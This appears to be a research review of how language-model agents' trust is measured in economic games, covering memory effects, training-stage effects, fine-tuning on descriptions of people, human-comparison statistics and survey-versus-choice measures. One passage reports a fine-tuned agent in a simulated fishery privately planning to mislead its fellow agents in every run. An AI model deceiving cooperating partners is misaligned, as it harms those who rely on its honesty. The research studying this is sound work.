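Lerman and Dover (2025), in *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans*, asked models for advice about people instead of having them play the trust game. In one of the five scenarios, the user has a friend who needs a loan to start a business. In the others, the model assesses a senior manager, a friend who is setting up a charity, a trip instructor and a babysitter. The prompt gives the person's age, gender and religion, and describes their competence, benevolence and integrity as high or low. Those traits come from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's account of trustworthiness.

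The combinations make 144 different profiles. Lerman and Dover ran each profile 12 times per scenario on each of five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for 43,200 runs in total. About 1,000 human participants answered the same questions, roughly 200 per scenario.

The models clearly responded to the descriptions, and which traits mattered depended on the job. The amount GPT-5 would lend correlated at 0.61 with how competent it judged the borrower to be, but at only 0.13 with how benevolent. The number of hours it would leave children with a babysitter correlated at 0.83 with judged competence and 0.51 with judged benevolence. This partly meets Castelfranchi and Falcone's requirement that trust should involve separate judgements of ability and willingness.

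The models also distinguished the three traits better than people did. In the manager scenario, people's ratings of benevolence and integrity had a correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.34 for GPT-5. People tend to see someone who seems kind as honest too, which psychologists call a halo effect. Lerman and Dover had varied the traits independently, so the models' answers matched the descriptions more closely but were less like human judgements.

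Lerman and Dover also conclude that the models are more rigid than people, because the traits explained much more of the variation in the models' decisions. In the donation scenario, the traits and demographics together explained almost none of the variation in people's answers. The comparison isn't quite fair, because each human answer came from a different person with their own idea of a reasonable donation, while the 12 repeats came from the same model. Answers from many people would vary more than repeated answers from one person. Lerman and Dover acknowledge another problem, which is that the models rated the person's traits in the same conversation, after naming an amount. This could inflate the link between the ratings and the amounts.

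The demographic results are more troubling. In the loan scenario, most models suggested about $5,000 more for a man than for a woman with the same description. Jewish borrowers got between $2,000 and $14,000 more than Christian ones, depending on the model, and in the donation scenario a 60-year-old could get up to $1,700 more than a 20-year-old. Demographics made little difference in the babysitter and trip scenarios, or in the manager scenario except with GPT-4o mini.

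Lerman and Dover found weaker and less consistent demographic effects in people. However, they had only about 200 human answers, compared with 1,728 runs for each model and scenario. Even if both were equally noisy, the margin of error for people would be nearly three times as wide, so a human bias of the same size could easily go undetected. The claim that models are more biased than people therefore needs a larger human sample. The gap for men is a problem for anyone who uses these models to assess loans, even if people show the same bias.

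### Longer records and less cooperation

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *The Memory Curse* that giving agents a longer record of their partner's behaviour often does harm. Copies of seven open models played four repeated games against each other for up to 500 rounds. The researchers told them in the prompt that each round had a 99% chance of being followed by another and that they should aim for the best long-term total. The researchers varied how many past rounds the agents could see, from none to 80.

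In the trust game, Gemma-3-12B cooperated in 51.2% of its decisions when shown two past rounds and in 9.5% when shown 80. Its average reward fell from 8.59 to 5.19. Cooperation declined with longer histories in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, and stayed at 95% or more in the other ten.

With no record of past rounds, which serves as a memoryless baseline, the seven models cooperated in 0.2% to 14.5% of their trust-game decisions, so almost all of the cooperation at two rounds depended on having a record to react to. Cooperation didn't rise steadily with the number of rounds shown. Gemma cooperated 1.4% of the time with no record, 0.1% with one round and 51.2% with two. Llama-3.3-70B cooperated every time with one round and about half the time with two. These two models would rank at opposite extremes in a test that showed one past round, but about equal in a test that showed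 two.

To test whether length itself reduced cooperation, Liu and colleagues kept 80 rounds in the prompt but replaced 78 of them with invented rounds in which everyone cooperated. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tried, so the content of the record was responsible, not the length of the prompt alone. A single defection provokes another, and a long window keeps both in the prompt for many rounds.

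This could be a grudge or imitation. Language models tend to continue patterns in their prompts, and 78 rounds of cooperation are a very strong pattern. An agent that copied the most common past action would behave the same way without any view of its partner. Giving the agent a record of two strangers' games before it meets a new partner would help separate the explanations, since the record should have a large effect only if the agent is imitating.

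In another experiment, an agent that saw two past rounds played against one that saw 80. The agent with the longer memory cooperated less, by 28 percentage points for Llama-4-Scout, although both had played the same game. In a separate experiment, the agents gave their decisions without writing out any reasoning, and the decline in cooperation was usually smaller. In the game that Liu and colleagues identify as its worst, Llama-3.3-70B with 80 rounds in view cooperated every time without written reasoning and 6.9% of the time with it. The typical effect is smaller. Their explanation is that written reasoning lets the model list past defections, which then make retaliation look justified.

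Finally, Liu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on samples of reasoning that looked ahead to future rounds. The samples all came from a public-goods game, but cooperation in the trust game with 80 visible rounds rose from 34.8% to 100%. They take this as evidence that forward-looking reasoning protects cooperation. They selected the samples for their style of reasoning, but 98% of them also ended in a cooperative choice, so the model may mostly have learned to cooperate. After training, it cooperated at least 92% of the time in the trust game, whatever the length of the record. A fixed habit of cooperating would produce the same result, and only a test against a partner who exploits the model could distinguish that habit from forward-looking reasoning.

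### Where in training the effect appears

Companies build a chat model in three stages: they train a base model to predict text, train it further on examples of good answers, and then adjust it using people's preferences or automatic rewards. *CoopShift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested all three stages of seven open model families in seven games of 200 rounds each, with either two or 40 past rounds in view.

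Averaged over the six games with two options, the longer record lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point in the base models, 8 points after training on examples and 11 points after the final stage. Most of the effect was therefore present after training on examples, before any training on preferences. In six of the seven model families, the longer record lowered cooperation more at the later stages than in the base model.

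A base model may be less affected only because it responds less to the game in general. In the game where players give up some of their own payoff to benefit others, the base models cooperated between 52.9% and 54.3% of the time at all four levels of benefit, which is close to the 50% expected from random choice. An agent that does not respond to the payoffs may well not respond to its partner's record either. On this view, the later training makes models more responsive in general, including to each other's defections in self-play.

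The cooperation rate in this study's trust game also measures more than trust. The game has one investor and two trustees, who all decide at the same time, and the rate counts them equally, so two-thirds of it depends on trustees returning money. A fall in the rate could mean that investors trusted less, or that trustees became less trustworthy while investors behaved as before.

### Training a model on descriptions of people

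The base and chat models in that comparison differ in many ways, so it can't show what in the training matters. Kumar and colleagues deliberately changed just one part of the training. They began with 1,625 realistic uses of AI, such as a researcher surveying a field, and had a language model write about each one in formats such as news articles, policy briefs and forum threads. Every document came in four matched versions with the same task and setting but different motives. People mostly use AI to help others in the first version, to advance their own legitimate goals in the second, just to finish the task in the third, and to exploit others in the fourth. For example, the researcher's literature review makes findings accessible to the public in the first version and misleads funders in the fourth.

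Kumar and colleagues then trained separate copies of Qwen3-32B on about 12,400 documents of each kind, using three random seeds. The trained copies played the trust game with identical prompts. The researchers sampled 24 transfers for each prompt and separately asked how much the model expected back if it sent the full $10.

Without a record of the partner's past behaviour, the copy trained on exploitative users expected less back than the copy trained on helpful users, whether the partner was a person, a user of an AI assistant or an AI agent. It also sent less to people and to users of AI assistants. So far, this looks like distrust learned from the training text.

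The comparison with the original, untrained Qwen is harder to explain. The original expected $11.30 back from a person and sent $1.54, while the copy trained on exploitative users expected only $9.73 but sent $3.47. Greater generosity might explain why the trained copy sent more despite expecting less, since it gave a person $3.02 in the dictator game and the original gave nothing, but the $3.02 figure varied widely between training runs. When the partner was an AI user, dictator-game giving rose by only $0.87 while trust-game transfers rose by $2.59, so generosity can't easily account for both increases.

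Supplied records produced a clearer pattern. The table shows the average transfer out of $10 after the prompt had listed ten past exchanges.

| Partner and record | Original model | Trained on helpful users | Trained on exploitative users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, generous record | $6.21 | $8.6 | $7.26 |
| AI user, generous record | $5.99 | $8.6 | $3.66 |
| Random device, generous record | $5.13 | $8.9 | $8.98 |
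| Person, exploitative record | $3.93 | $4.3 | $0.08 |
| Random device, exploitative record | $3.64 | $5.4 | $7.19 |

In the last two rows, the original model sent nearly the same amount to a person as to a device with the same bad record, so the training created the distinction. The second row shows that the distrust is strongest towards the group in the documents. The copy trained on exploitative users sent about twice as much to a person as to an AI user with the same generous record.

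However, only about half of the gap between $0.08 and $7.19 comes from distrust of people. The training reduced transfers to the person by $3.85 and raised transfers to the device by $3.55. Nobody has explained why reading about dishonest people should make an unprofitable device more attractive. A tester who looked only at the gap would miss this increase, so it is worth including the untrained model in the table.

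Kumar and colleagues tested whether the model had learned about people or had absorbed stories of AI behaving badly. They trained two more copies, one on documents that described exploitative people but not how the assistant behaves, and the other on existing texts about misaligned AI. When the partner had an exploitative record, the first copy sent $2.09 to a person and $9.35 to the device, while the second sent $0.71 and $1.19. The large gap between people and devices appeared only when the documents described exploitative people.

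### Three bad exchanges and ten

The length of the record had a strange effect here too. After three exploitative exchanges, the copies trained on helpful and on exploitative users both sent a person nothing. After ten, the copy trained on exploitative users still sent almost nothing, but the copy trained on helpful users sent $4.3. The three exchanges were the first three of the ten, so the copy trained on helpful users sent more after seeing seven further exchanges from the same exploitative history.

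No sensible rule for learning about a partner would produce this result. It is also the opposite of the memory curse, where more history usually meant less cooperation, although agents in those games saw their own past rounds and here they read about somebody else's. The model may read a table of ten exchanges differently from a short list, perhaps as data to analyse rather than as a warning, but this is a guess. It is worth testing records of several lengths, because with only three exchanges the two copies would have looked equally cautious.

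Kumar and colleagues gave the models ordinary requests and asked what the user's intentions were. The copy trained on exploitative users inferred bad intentions behind 78% of harmless requests, while no other version exceeded 2%. When the requests were ambiguous, a history of exploitative requests made the other trained copies more suspicious but left this one unchanged. This doesn't show that it ignores a user's history, because it already inferred bad intentions behind 99% of the ambiguous requests without any history and had almost no room to become more suspicious.

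### What held up on a second model

Kumar and colleagues repeated the work on OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, and some of the results carried over. The copy trained on helpful users sent $3.4 to a stranger with no record, while the copy trained on exploitative users sent $1.1. The second copy also favoured a device over a person with the same bad record.

Three things didn't replicate:

- The expected returns came out in the opposite order. The copy trained on exploitative users expected slightly more back from a stranger ($13.2 against $12.6), although it sent less.
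- Training on exploitative users lowered transfers to a stranger below the original OLMo's $2.3, whereas in Qwen it had raised them.
- With the exploitative record, Qwen's distrustful copy sent more to the device than its trusting copy did. In OLMo, the trusting copy sent more to the device as well, $6.5 against $3.5.

The first of these matters most for calling the effect trust, since most definitions of trust include an expectation. In OLMo, the training changed the transfers in the predicted direction without a matching change in expectations. Either the question about returns doesn't capture what drives the choice, or the training changed something else, such as a general willingness to hand money over.

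### Training and prompting as sources of trust behaviour

When a system prompt or persona changes a transfer, a tester can delete it and see the transfer change back. The copies of Qwen received the same prompts but behaved differently, so the cause lay in their parameters, and reading the prompts would not reveal it. The documents described what people are like, and the model's treatment of people in the trust game changed even though the documents didn't tell it how to play.

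Even when exploitative documents made up only 1% of the training text and ordinary web pages the rest, the model endorsed their view of AI users 64.4% of the time, compared with 13.3% after training on web pages alone. Transfers tracked the share of exploitative documents less closely. But the documents were artificial and all presented the same view during a short period of extra training. Real training data contains many views of human nature, and the experiment can't show how much of an ordinary model's behaviour comes from such descriptions.

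Training on exploitative users made the agent less trustworthy as well as less trusting, and the effects reached beyond money games. In a simulated fishery, five agents share a lake and can fish for twelve months if they limit their catch. Groups of five original Qwen agents always lasted the full year. When a copy trained on exploitative users replaced one member, none of the 15 groups lasted the year, and in every run that agent privately planned to mislead the others in its first month. When the replacement was a copy trained on helpful users, 14 of 15 groups lasted. All the agents in this test had some extra training in using tools, to reduce formatting errors.

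A test result therefore applies only to the model version tested. A company can retrain a model and keep its name, and a pipeline whose prompts haven't changed may then rely on its partners more or less than before. Testers would catch many such changes by rerunning a small set of supplied records after each update, with both a person and a device as partners and both short and long histories.

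## Comparing the results with human data

Retraining can also make a model more or less like people. To measure this, a tester has to decide which kind of similarity to measure, because two groups can match in one respect and differ in all the others. The table compares ten imaginary people with ten agents that play them. Each person and each agent has $10 to send.

| Comparison | People | Agents |
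|---|---|---|
| Average sent | $5 | $5 |
| Spread | Three send nothing, four send $5, three send $10 | All ten send $5 |
| Response when the partner can return nothing | Average falls to $3 | Average stays at $5 |
| Course over ten rounds | Average falls to $2 | Average stays at $5 |
| Individuals | Ann sends nothing and Ben sends $10 | The agents playing Ann and Ben both send $5 |

The agents here are ten copies of the five-dollar program, and in a paper that reported only averages they would appear to match the human data perfectly. Xie and colleagues use "behavioural alignment" for the third and fourth kinds of similarity, which concern what affects a behaviour and how it changes over time.

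The Wasserstein distance, a common measure of the difference in spread, is the smallest average amount by which one group's choices would have to move to match the other's. Three of the agents' choices would have to drop from $5 to nothing and three would have to rise to $10, so the distance is (3 × 5 + 3 × 5) / 10 = $3.

Predictions about individuals need a benchmark, since guessing $5 for everyone is right for four of these ten people. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, describes a measure called completeness. It places a model's error *E* between that of a naive guess and the lowest error anyone could achieve with the same information:

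$$\text{completeness} = \frac{E_{\text{naive}} - E_{\text{model}}}{E_{\text{naive}} - E_{\text{best}}}$$

Guessing $5 for everyone is wrong by $3 on average. Suppose people's choices vary so much from day to day that even the best prediction would be wrong by $1 on average. A set of digital twins with an average error of $2.50 would then have a completeness of (3 − 2.50) / (3 − 1), or 25%, while the ten agents in the table would score zero.

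### The case that chatbots behave like people

The best-known evidence for similarity comes from Mei, Xie and colleagues (2023), whose *A Turing Test* appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024. They compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with 88,595 people, mostly college and high-school students, who had played economic games on MobLab, a classroom platform. The six games were the dictator, ultimatum, trust and public-goods games, a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and a test of risk-taking in which players open boxes for money and lose everything if one contains a bomb. The chatbots got the same instructions as the students and played each role 30 times in separate sessions.

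To score a chatbot, the researchers drew one of its choices and one human choice at random, and the choice that was more common among people won. Averaged over all the roles, GPT-4 won 45.2% of these comparisons, tied 23.5% and lost 31.3%. A random person put in the chatbot's place won 39.5%, and GPT-3.5 won 30.0%.

The chatbots' reactions to events also resembled people's. In the prisoner's dilemma, every GPT-4 session that had cooperated in the first round switched to defection after its partner defected. Both chatbots sent more money as trustor if they had already played the trustee, and people's choices also change after they have played the other role. These reactions are better evidence of similarity than a matching average, although Mei and colleagues describe their tests of learning and framing as "far from systematic".

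The test differs from the usual Turing test, in which a human judge talks to a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. Jones and Bergen (2026) found in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* that three AI systems now pass the usual test when suitably prompted. An AI that passes for a person in conversation may still share money quite differently from people.

In the trust game, GPT-4 won 53.0% of comparisons as the trustee, against 41.3% for a random person, but only 24.8% as the trustor, against 42.4% for a random person. The students tended towards the extremes, and many sent everything, while GPT-4 generally sent half. So GPT-4 did worse than a random person in the one role that measures trust, although the study as a whole is leading evidence for similarity between models and people.

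A follow-up with chatbots from five companies found the same result. *How Different AI Chatbots Behave?* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2024) collected 50 answers per role from models including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. As trustors with $100, the five main models sent between $50 and $53.20 on average. Each won between 12.8% and 31.3% of its comparisons in that role and lost more often than it won.

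The trust game is also a problem for Mei and colleagues' explanation of the chatbots' choices. They found that the chatbots act as if maximising an equal mix of their own payoff and their partner's. But each dollar sent adds two dollars to the joint total, so a trustor with that aim should send all $100. Sending half looks more like a preference for even splits.

### How a fixed answer can beat a person

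An agent can do well on this measure by never varying its answer. Suppose people choose among three options with shares of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and a program always gives the second. It wins whenever the person chooses something else, which is half the time, and ties otherwise. It never loses. A random person wins less often:

$$0.5 \times (0.2 + 0.3) + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.31$$

Two random people tie with a probability of 0.2² + 0.5² + 0.3² = 0.38, and the first person wins or loses with a probability of 0.31 each. An agent that reproduced the human shares exactly would also score 0.31, which is lower than the 0.50 scored by a program with no variation.

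Mei and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and add that the result would be different if the judge also knew how the AI plays. In the example, such a judge would know that any answer other than the second must come from the person, so the AI could tie but never win.

An agent that played like a random person would win about 39.5% of the time. GPT-4 won significantly more often, at 45.2%, which is evidence that it plays differently from people, although the abstract describes it as "statistically indistinguishable from a random human". GPT-4 stuck more closely to the common choices than people do.

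Xie, Liu and colleagues therefore added the Wasserstein distance. Llama 3.1 405B had the best win rate of the five main models, 46.4%, but the second-worst match to the human spread. Of all 17 models, an old version of GPT-3.5 matched the human spread most closely, probably because its answers were more varied. Llama 3.1 and Mistral Large 2 were about five times closer to each other than either was to people, so mixing the two would hardly widen the range of behaviour.

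Whether a narrow spread is a fault depends on what the agents represent. As in Lerman and Dover's comparison, the human answers came from many people, while each chatbot's answers came from a single model. An agent that plays one person, such as Emily Johnson, should perhaps be consistent, but 1,000 agents that stand in for a population shouldn't all answer like the same person.

### A less famous game

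A model can also match people because its training data included the published results. Gao, Burtch and colleagues investigated this in *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (2024), using a lesser-known game from 2012. Two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels and get what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more. Asking for 20 is safe, 19 beats a player who asks for 20, 18 beats one who asks for 19, and so on. The number chosen shows how many steps ahead a player has thought.

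People typically reasoned three steps, to 17. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions with each of eight models from early 2024 or before, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and most of the models chose 19 or 20, which takes one step or none. GPT-3.5 was the exception and reasoned further, but its answers were more scattered than people's. For all eight models, the distribution of answers differed significantly from that of the 108 people in the original experiment.

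Gao and colleagues then tried to make the models more human:

- They asked for step-by-step reasoning, told the model to take a deep breath, and said the task mattered to the user's career. This had little effect on the largest models and didn't make the smaller ones more human-like.
- They gave the models personas based on the demographic details of 143 real Americans. The answers became no more varied.
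- They showed the models three worked answers, and the models mostly copied them.
- They let GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 consult the original paper. The match improved, but a significant difference remained.
- They trained models further on the choices and reasons that the original players had given. A version of GPT-4o trained in this way was the only model whose answers the test couldn't distinguish from people's.

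The last result is weaker than it sounds because the researchers compared GPT-4o with the same people whose answers it had been trained on. Liang explains that the usual safeguard is to train a model on one part of the data and test it on another. Gao and colleagues don't claim that the trained model would do well on a new game. They also tried Centaur, a model that other researchers had trained on a large collection of human experiments, but its behaviour didn't match people's in this game.

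To test for memorisation, Gao and colleagues asked each model 100 times to reproduce the game's instructions. The best model succeeded 2.9% of the time. For the beauty contest, a famous game in which players try to guess two-thirds of the group's average guess, the models succeeded 75% to 100% of the time. Earlier studies had found that models reason at least as deeply as people in that game, but Gao and colleagues suspect that those models relied on memory rather than reasoning.

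That is plausible, but results from two games aren't enough to establish it. Some models misread the rules of the shekel game. Both Claude 3 models, for example, interpreted them as giving the bonus to the player who asked for one shekel *more*. A newer model that interpreted the rules correctly might reason further ahead without having memorised anything. A model's ability to recite a game's instructions also doesn't show that it has memorised how people played.

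Neither of these games measures trust, because a player only has to guess what the others will do and never depends on their goodwill. But the worry about memory also applies to the trust game, since its results have been in print since 1995.

### Testing whether a model recognises the game

A tester can begin as Gao and colleagues did, by asking the model for the instructions. It also helps to show the model the prompt in a separate conversation and ask which experiment it comes from and what people usually do. But a model may be influenced by studies it can't name, so the tester should also change the game itself. The table gives four versions of the trust game with $10 to send.

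| Version | What changes | What a player who follows the rules should do |
|---|---|---|
| New story | A gardener gives seeds to a neighbour, with the same payoffs | Send about as much as before |
| Altered payoff | The experimenter multiplies the money by 1.5 instead of 3 | Send less, if the aim is profit |
| Forced return, tripled | The partner must send back everything it receives | Send all $10 |
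| Forced return, halved | The same, but the experimenter halves the money | Send nothing |

With a multiplier of 1.5, the trustor gains only if the partner returns more than two-thirds of what it receives, compared with one-third in the usual game. In the two forced-return versions, whatever the trustor does, the partner ends with nothing, so neither trust nor kindness should affect the choice. Sending $10 returns $30 when the money triples and $5 when it halves, so the right choice reverses when one number in the prompt changes. An agent that sends $5 in both versions either hasn't followed the rules or is playing a different game from memory.

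A model that can work out the forced-return tests may still repeat the published answer from memory in the ordinary game, where the wording is familiar. The new story helps check for this. If transfers change a lot when only the story changes, the familiar wording may have produced the original result. But the new story could also have changed how generous the model is, so using several different stories is better than using one.

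People need to play the new versions too, because without their choices a tester can show that an agent responds sensibly but not that it responds as people do. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, recommends searching large public training datasets for a new game's payoffs and names before testing any model on it. Searching first stops a researcher from attributing results to memorisation only when those results are inconvenient.

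Memorised results can't explain every match between language models and human data. *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) cites evidence that language models can accurately predict the effects found in experiments published after the models' training ended.

### New partners and later rounds

Two studies from 2026 looked at whether agents respond to changing partners and repeated play as people do. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026), five small open models played 100 rounds. The researchers called the two moves "blue" and "yellow" to disguise the game, though a model could still recognise the prisoner's dilemma from the payoffs. In one condition the agent kept the same partner, and in the other the prompt told it that its partner would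 change.

People cooperated in 56.1% of rounds with a fixed partner and in 28.5% with changing partners. This makes sense, because when partners change, cooperating now can't earn a partner's cooperation later. The models mostly didn't react this way. Qwen cooperated every time in both conditions, and Gemma only dropped from 93% to 88%. Phi rose from 28% to 50%, although its 28% with a fixed partner was very close to the human rate with changing partners.

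The comparison with people isn't quite fair, because the models played against copies of themselves. Each round of mutual cooperation earned three points, and Qwen earned exactly 300 points in each condition, so its partner can never have defected. The human players did meet defectors, and Qwen might have become less cooperative if its partners had been as unreliable.

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, studied how contributions changed over ten rounds of a public-goods game in which four players each got 20 tokens a round. In an experiment in St. Gallen, people's contributions fell by an average of 0.91 tokens a round. Teo ran six sizes of the Qwen 2.5 model in 360 set-ups, which varied the temperature, the framing and other settings. For every model size, contributions rose by an average of between 0.13 and 0.24 tokens a round, and no set-up matched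 the human decline.

The largest model did react to other players in a human-like way when the prompt stated their average contribution. For each extra token the others gave, it gave between 0.47 and 0.70 more, depending on temperature, compared with 0.5 to 0.7 for people who cooperate conditionally. The same model can therefore respond to changes in others' contributions much as people do, but still behave differently from people over time.

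Teo concludes that the models retrieve a fixed strategy for each type of game and don't update it as they play. But contributions could also stay flat because identical agents give each other little to react to. If all four contribute ten tokens, a player who responds to the others has no reason to change. Adding a scripted player who contributes nothing would show whether the agents can't adjust or had no reason to.

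The study also found that raising the temperature reproduces human variety poorly, because it scatters a model's choices around a single value, whereas people differ in how they approach the game. Pooling agents with different settings raised the relative spread from 0.109 to 0.179, close to the human value of 0.200, but two groups can have a similar spread and still make different choices.

Both games resemble the trust game, since a player who cooperates can lose out if others don't, much as a trustor can. But all the players choose at once, and they may cooperate out of generosity or habit rather than trust. These results are a reason to run the same comparisons in a trust game, where agents might do better or worse.

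### Whether models play the textbook solution

In *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, Teo offers a general theory of why models and people differ. People can't fully work out the best strategy, so their choices equal the game-theoretic solution plus a correction, δ. Language models have read the solutions to famous games and can retrieve them, so they should lack the correction:

$$y_{\text{person}} = y_{\text{textbook}} + \delta, \qquad y_{\text{model}} = y_{\text{textbook}}$$

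This fits the beauty contest, where several studies found that models play closer to the textbook solution than people do. It doesn't fit the trust game, where the textbook trustor sends nothing and most models send about half. It also conflicts with some of the evidence Teo collects. In a 2023 experiment by Brookins and DeBacker, GPT-3.5 cooperated in 65% of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, compared with 37% for people. The textbook answer is never to cooperate, so GPT-3.5 was further from it than people were.

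The theory could still hold if it were widened to include other things that models retrieve from their training, such as published human averages or a general preference for fairness. It would then predict much less, because almost any choice could come from something in the model's training data. Two of Teo's proposed tests are useful whether or not the theory is right. One checks whether a player's earlier choices affect its later ones, and the other whether the gap between its choices and the textbook solution stays stable over at least five rewordings of the game.

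### Models that return probabilities

Another approach is to use a decision model, which reads a description of a situation with a list of options and returns a probability for each option, without writing any text. Saxena and colleagues compared ten decision models with eight language models, including GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon. One of their tests used the human data from Mei and colleagues for seven roles, including both roles in the trust game. They grouped the choices in each role into ten ranges, such as $0 to $9.

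The four decision models that lead a general benchmark were significantly closer to the spread of human answers in 79 of 80 comparisons with language models. All the language models had higher win rates than the decision models, and several had higher win rates than people. So the newer language models still cluster around the most common human answer, as GPT-4 did.

The decision models' advantage is less impressive next to a simple baseline. A player that chose all ten ranges equally often would have matched the spread of human answers better than Jev, one of the four leading models. The best of the four, from Perplexity, beat that baseline by only 2.4% of the range of possible answers. These figures also average over all seven roles, so they don't show whether decision models are better at imitating trustors.

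Some human variation may not be worth imitating. In another of the datasets that Saxena and colleagues used, job applicants chose between two positions, and an estimated 25% to 30% weren't paying attention and chose at random. The rate was below 10% for nearly all the models. A simulation meant to predict survey results should include careless answers, but one meant to explain why people trust each other may be better without them.

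### Personas, equivalence and the human sample

Statistical tests treat the people in an experiment as a sample from a population, but personas aren't a sample in that sense. If GPT-4 writes 53 characters, their average transfer describes the kind of characters GPT-4 writes, and running 5,000 of them only measures that average more precisely. Basing personas on real people improves the mix of ages and jobs, but it may not make the choices any more varied, as the personas of the 143 Americans show.

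A small study can easily miss a real difference between agents and people, yet researchers also often conclude that the two behave alike because a test found no significant difference. Suppose 32 people send amounts with a standard deviation of $3.50. The standard error of their average is 62 cents, so even if the agents' average were known perfectly, a gap of $1 wouldn't be significant at the usual 5% level.

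An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim of similarity. The researcher first decides how large a difference would still be unimportant, say 50 cents. The two averages count as equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −$0.50 and +$0.50. With 32 people, the interval extends about $1 either side of the estimate, so the test can't succeed. Even if the two averages came out identical, the number of people *n* would have to satisfy

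$$1.645 \times \frac{3.5}{\sqrt{n}} \le 0.5 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge 133$$

Running more agents doesn't make up for having too few human participants. The same reasoning applies when comparing the spread of choices. A good yardstick there is the distance between two separate groups of people. If the agents are no further from one group than the other group is, they have passed a demanding test.

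The choice of human group can also determine the result. In the six-country study, *The determinants of trust*, 40% of trustors sent exactly half, the most common choice. A program that always sent half would win 60% of comparisons with those people and tie the rest on the measure that Mei and colleagues used. GPT-4 generally sent half and lost 65.2% of its comparisons with the MobLab students. The two games also had different stakes and instructions, so a researcher who claims that an agent trusts as people do should say which people, which game and when they played it.

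## Comparing what agents say about trust with what they do

Instead of running the games, a tester could ask the agent whether it trusts its partner. The answer would measure stated trust, whereas revealed trust is inferred from choices with something at stake. Asking is much quicker, and social scientists have measured trust between people this way for decades. But in the best-known comparison of the two, people's answers did little to predict how much money they would send.

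### What surveys predicted in people

The General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, includes a question about whether "most people can be trusted" or you can't be too careful. In *Measuring Trust*, Glaeser, Laibson and colleagues (2000) put this question and many others to Harvard undergraduates, who played a trust game three to four weeks later. The first player could send the second up to $15, and the experimenters doubled whatever was sent. Students who said that most people can be trusted sent only 22 cents more than the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

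Only two of the twelve attitude measures predicted the amount sent, and both were about strangers. Students who disagreed that "you can't trust strangers anymore" sent $2.21 more than those who agreed. Questions about past behaviour also predicted the amount better than the general question did. An index of how often students lent money, lent possessions or left their door unlocked correlated at 0.22 with the amount sent.

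The general questions did predict how much a student gave back as the second player. Glaeser and colleagues suggest that people start from their own trustworthiness when judging other people's. If so, these questions measure trustworthiness better than they measure trust.

This evidence against surveys is weaker than it may sound. Of the 96 senders, 71% sent the full $15, which left little variation to predict. The 22-cent difference also had a standard error of about $1.02, so the true difference could be from about −$1.80 to $2.25. Aksoy, Harwell and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring trust*, reproduced the result under the same rules. But when they gave both players starting money, as in the 1995 investment game, the survey answers did correlate with the amount sent. One possible reason is that a sender whose partner starts with nothing may send money just to reduce the inequality between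 them. Xie and colleagues' prompts don't mention starting money for the partner either, so a tester who adds a questionnaire to their game could have the same problem.

In a study of German households, survey answers predicted what people sent but not what they returned, the opposite of the Harvard pattern. *Understanding Trust*, an economics paper, reconciles the two results by dividing trust into a belief about other people and a preference. The amount sent reflects both, while the general survey question mostly measures the belief. The same division may apply to agents. For instance, Kumar and colleagues' retrained OLMo predicted that a stranger would return slightly more, but it sent less.

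A test should therefore use at least two kinds of measure, with different weaknesses. A transfer may reflect generosity, and an answer to a question may reflect politeness. If a change of partner moves both in the same direction, neither generosity nor politeness alone is a good explanation. Two questionnaires wouldn't help in this way, because a polite agent would score highly on both. (A third option is to count how often an agent pays to check its partner's work.)

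### Twenty-four ways to build trust

Buyl and colleagues (2025) compared three kinds of measure in *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models*. They tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 in July 2025, always pairing a model with a copy of itself. They tried to raise the trustor's trust in three ways:

- In generated rapport, the trustee made small talk for three turns. Eight versions of its instructions told it to use humour, compliments, empathy and so on, or gave no advice at all.
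- In scripted dialogue, the researchers put one of six prewritten conversations into the trustor's history. In one, the two are planning a podcast together, and in another the trustor thanks the trustee for helping with its anxiety.
- In the third approach, the trustor's system prompt described the relationship. Four of the five versions made the partner a trusted colleague, mentor or similar figure, and the fifth said only that the trustor was talking to another language model.

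The researchers ran the five system prompts with and without small talk, for 24 variants in all. After each variant, they measured the trustor's trust with a questionnaire, money and persuasion.

The questionnaire was Rempel's trust scale, which psychologists developed for people in close relationships. It has 18 questions, six each on dependability, faith and predictability. Buyl and colleagues reworded the questions so that the trustee could ask about itself, as in "Do I behave in a consistent manner?" The trustor answered each one with a number from 1 to 7.

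The money measure used 36 prompts, covering twelve games with budgets of $10, $1,000 and $100,000. For persuasion, the researchers used 434 contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether the moon has an atmosphere, and 1,225 questions about which of two political figures had done more good. The trustee wrote one message arguing against the trustor's usual answer, and the researchers reused it word for word in every condition, so any difference between conditions came from the surrounding conversation or system prompt.

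They scored each variant against a control reply, which the same model gave in a new conversation with no small talk and no system prompt. If *s* is the average score on a scale from 0 to 100%, the result is

$$\text{change} = s_{\text{variant}} - s_{\text{control}}$$

This measures how much a variant changed the model's answers, not how trusting the model is. A model that starts with the most trusting answer can only stay there or become less trusting. In the $10 games, the three models' control scores were between 58% and 79%, so some had much less room to rise than others.

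### Measures that disagreed

Averaging over the models and over the variants of each approach gives the following changes, in percentage points, for one measure of each kind.

| Approach | Faith questions | $1,000 games | Contentious questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated rapport | +10.5 | −2.9 | +17.1 |
| Scripted dialogue | +8.8 | +4.5 | +13.0 |
| System prompt | +3.3 | +10.0 | +11.9 |
| System prompt and rapport | +10.0 | −0.2 | +21.0 |

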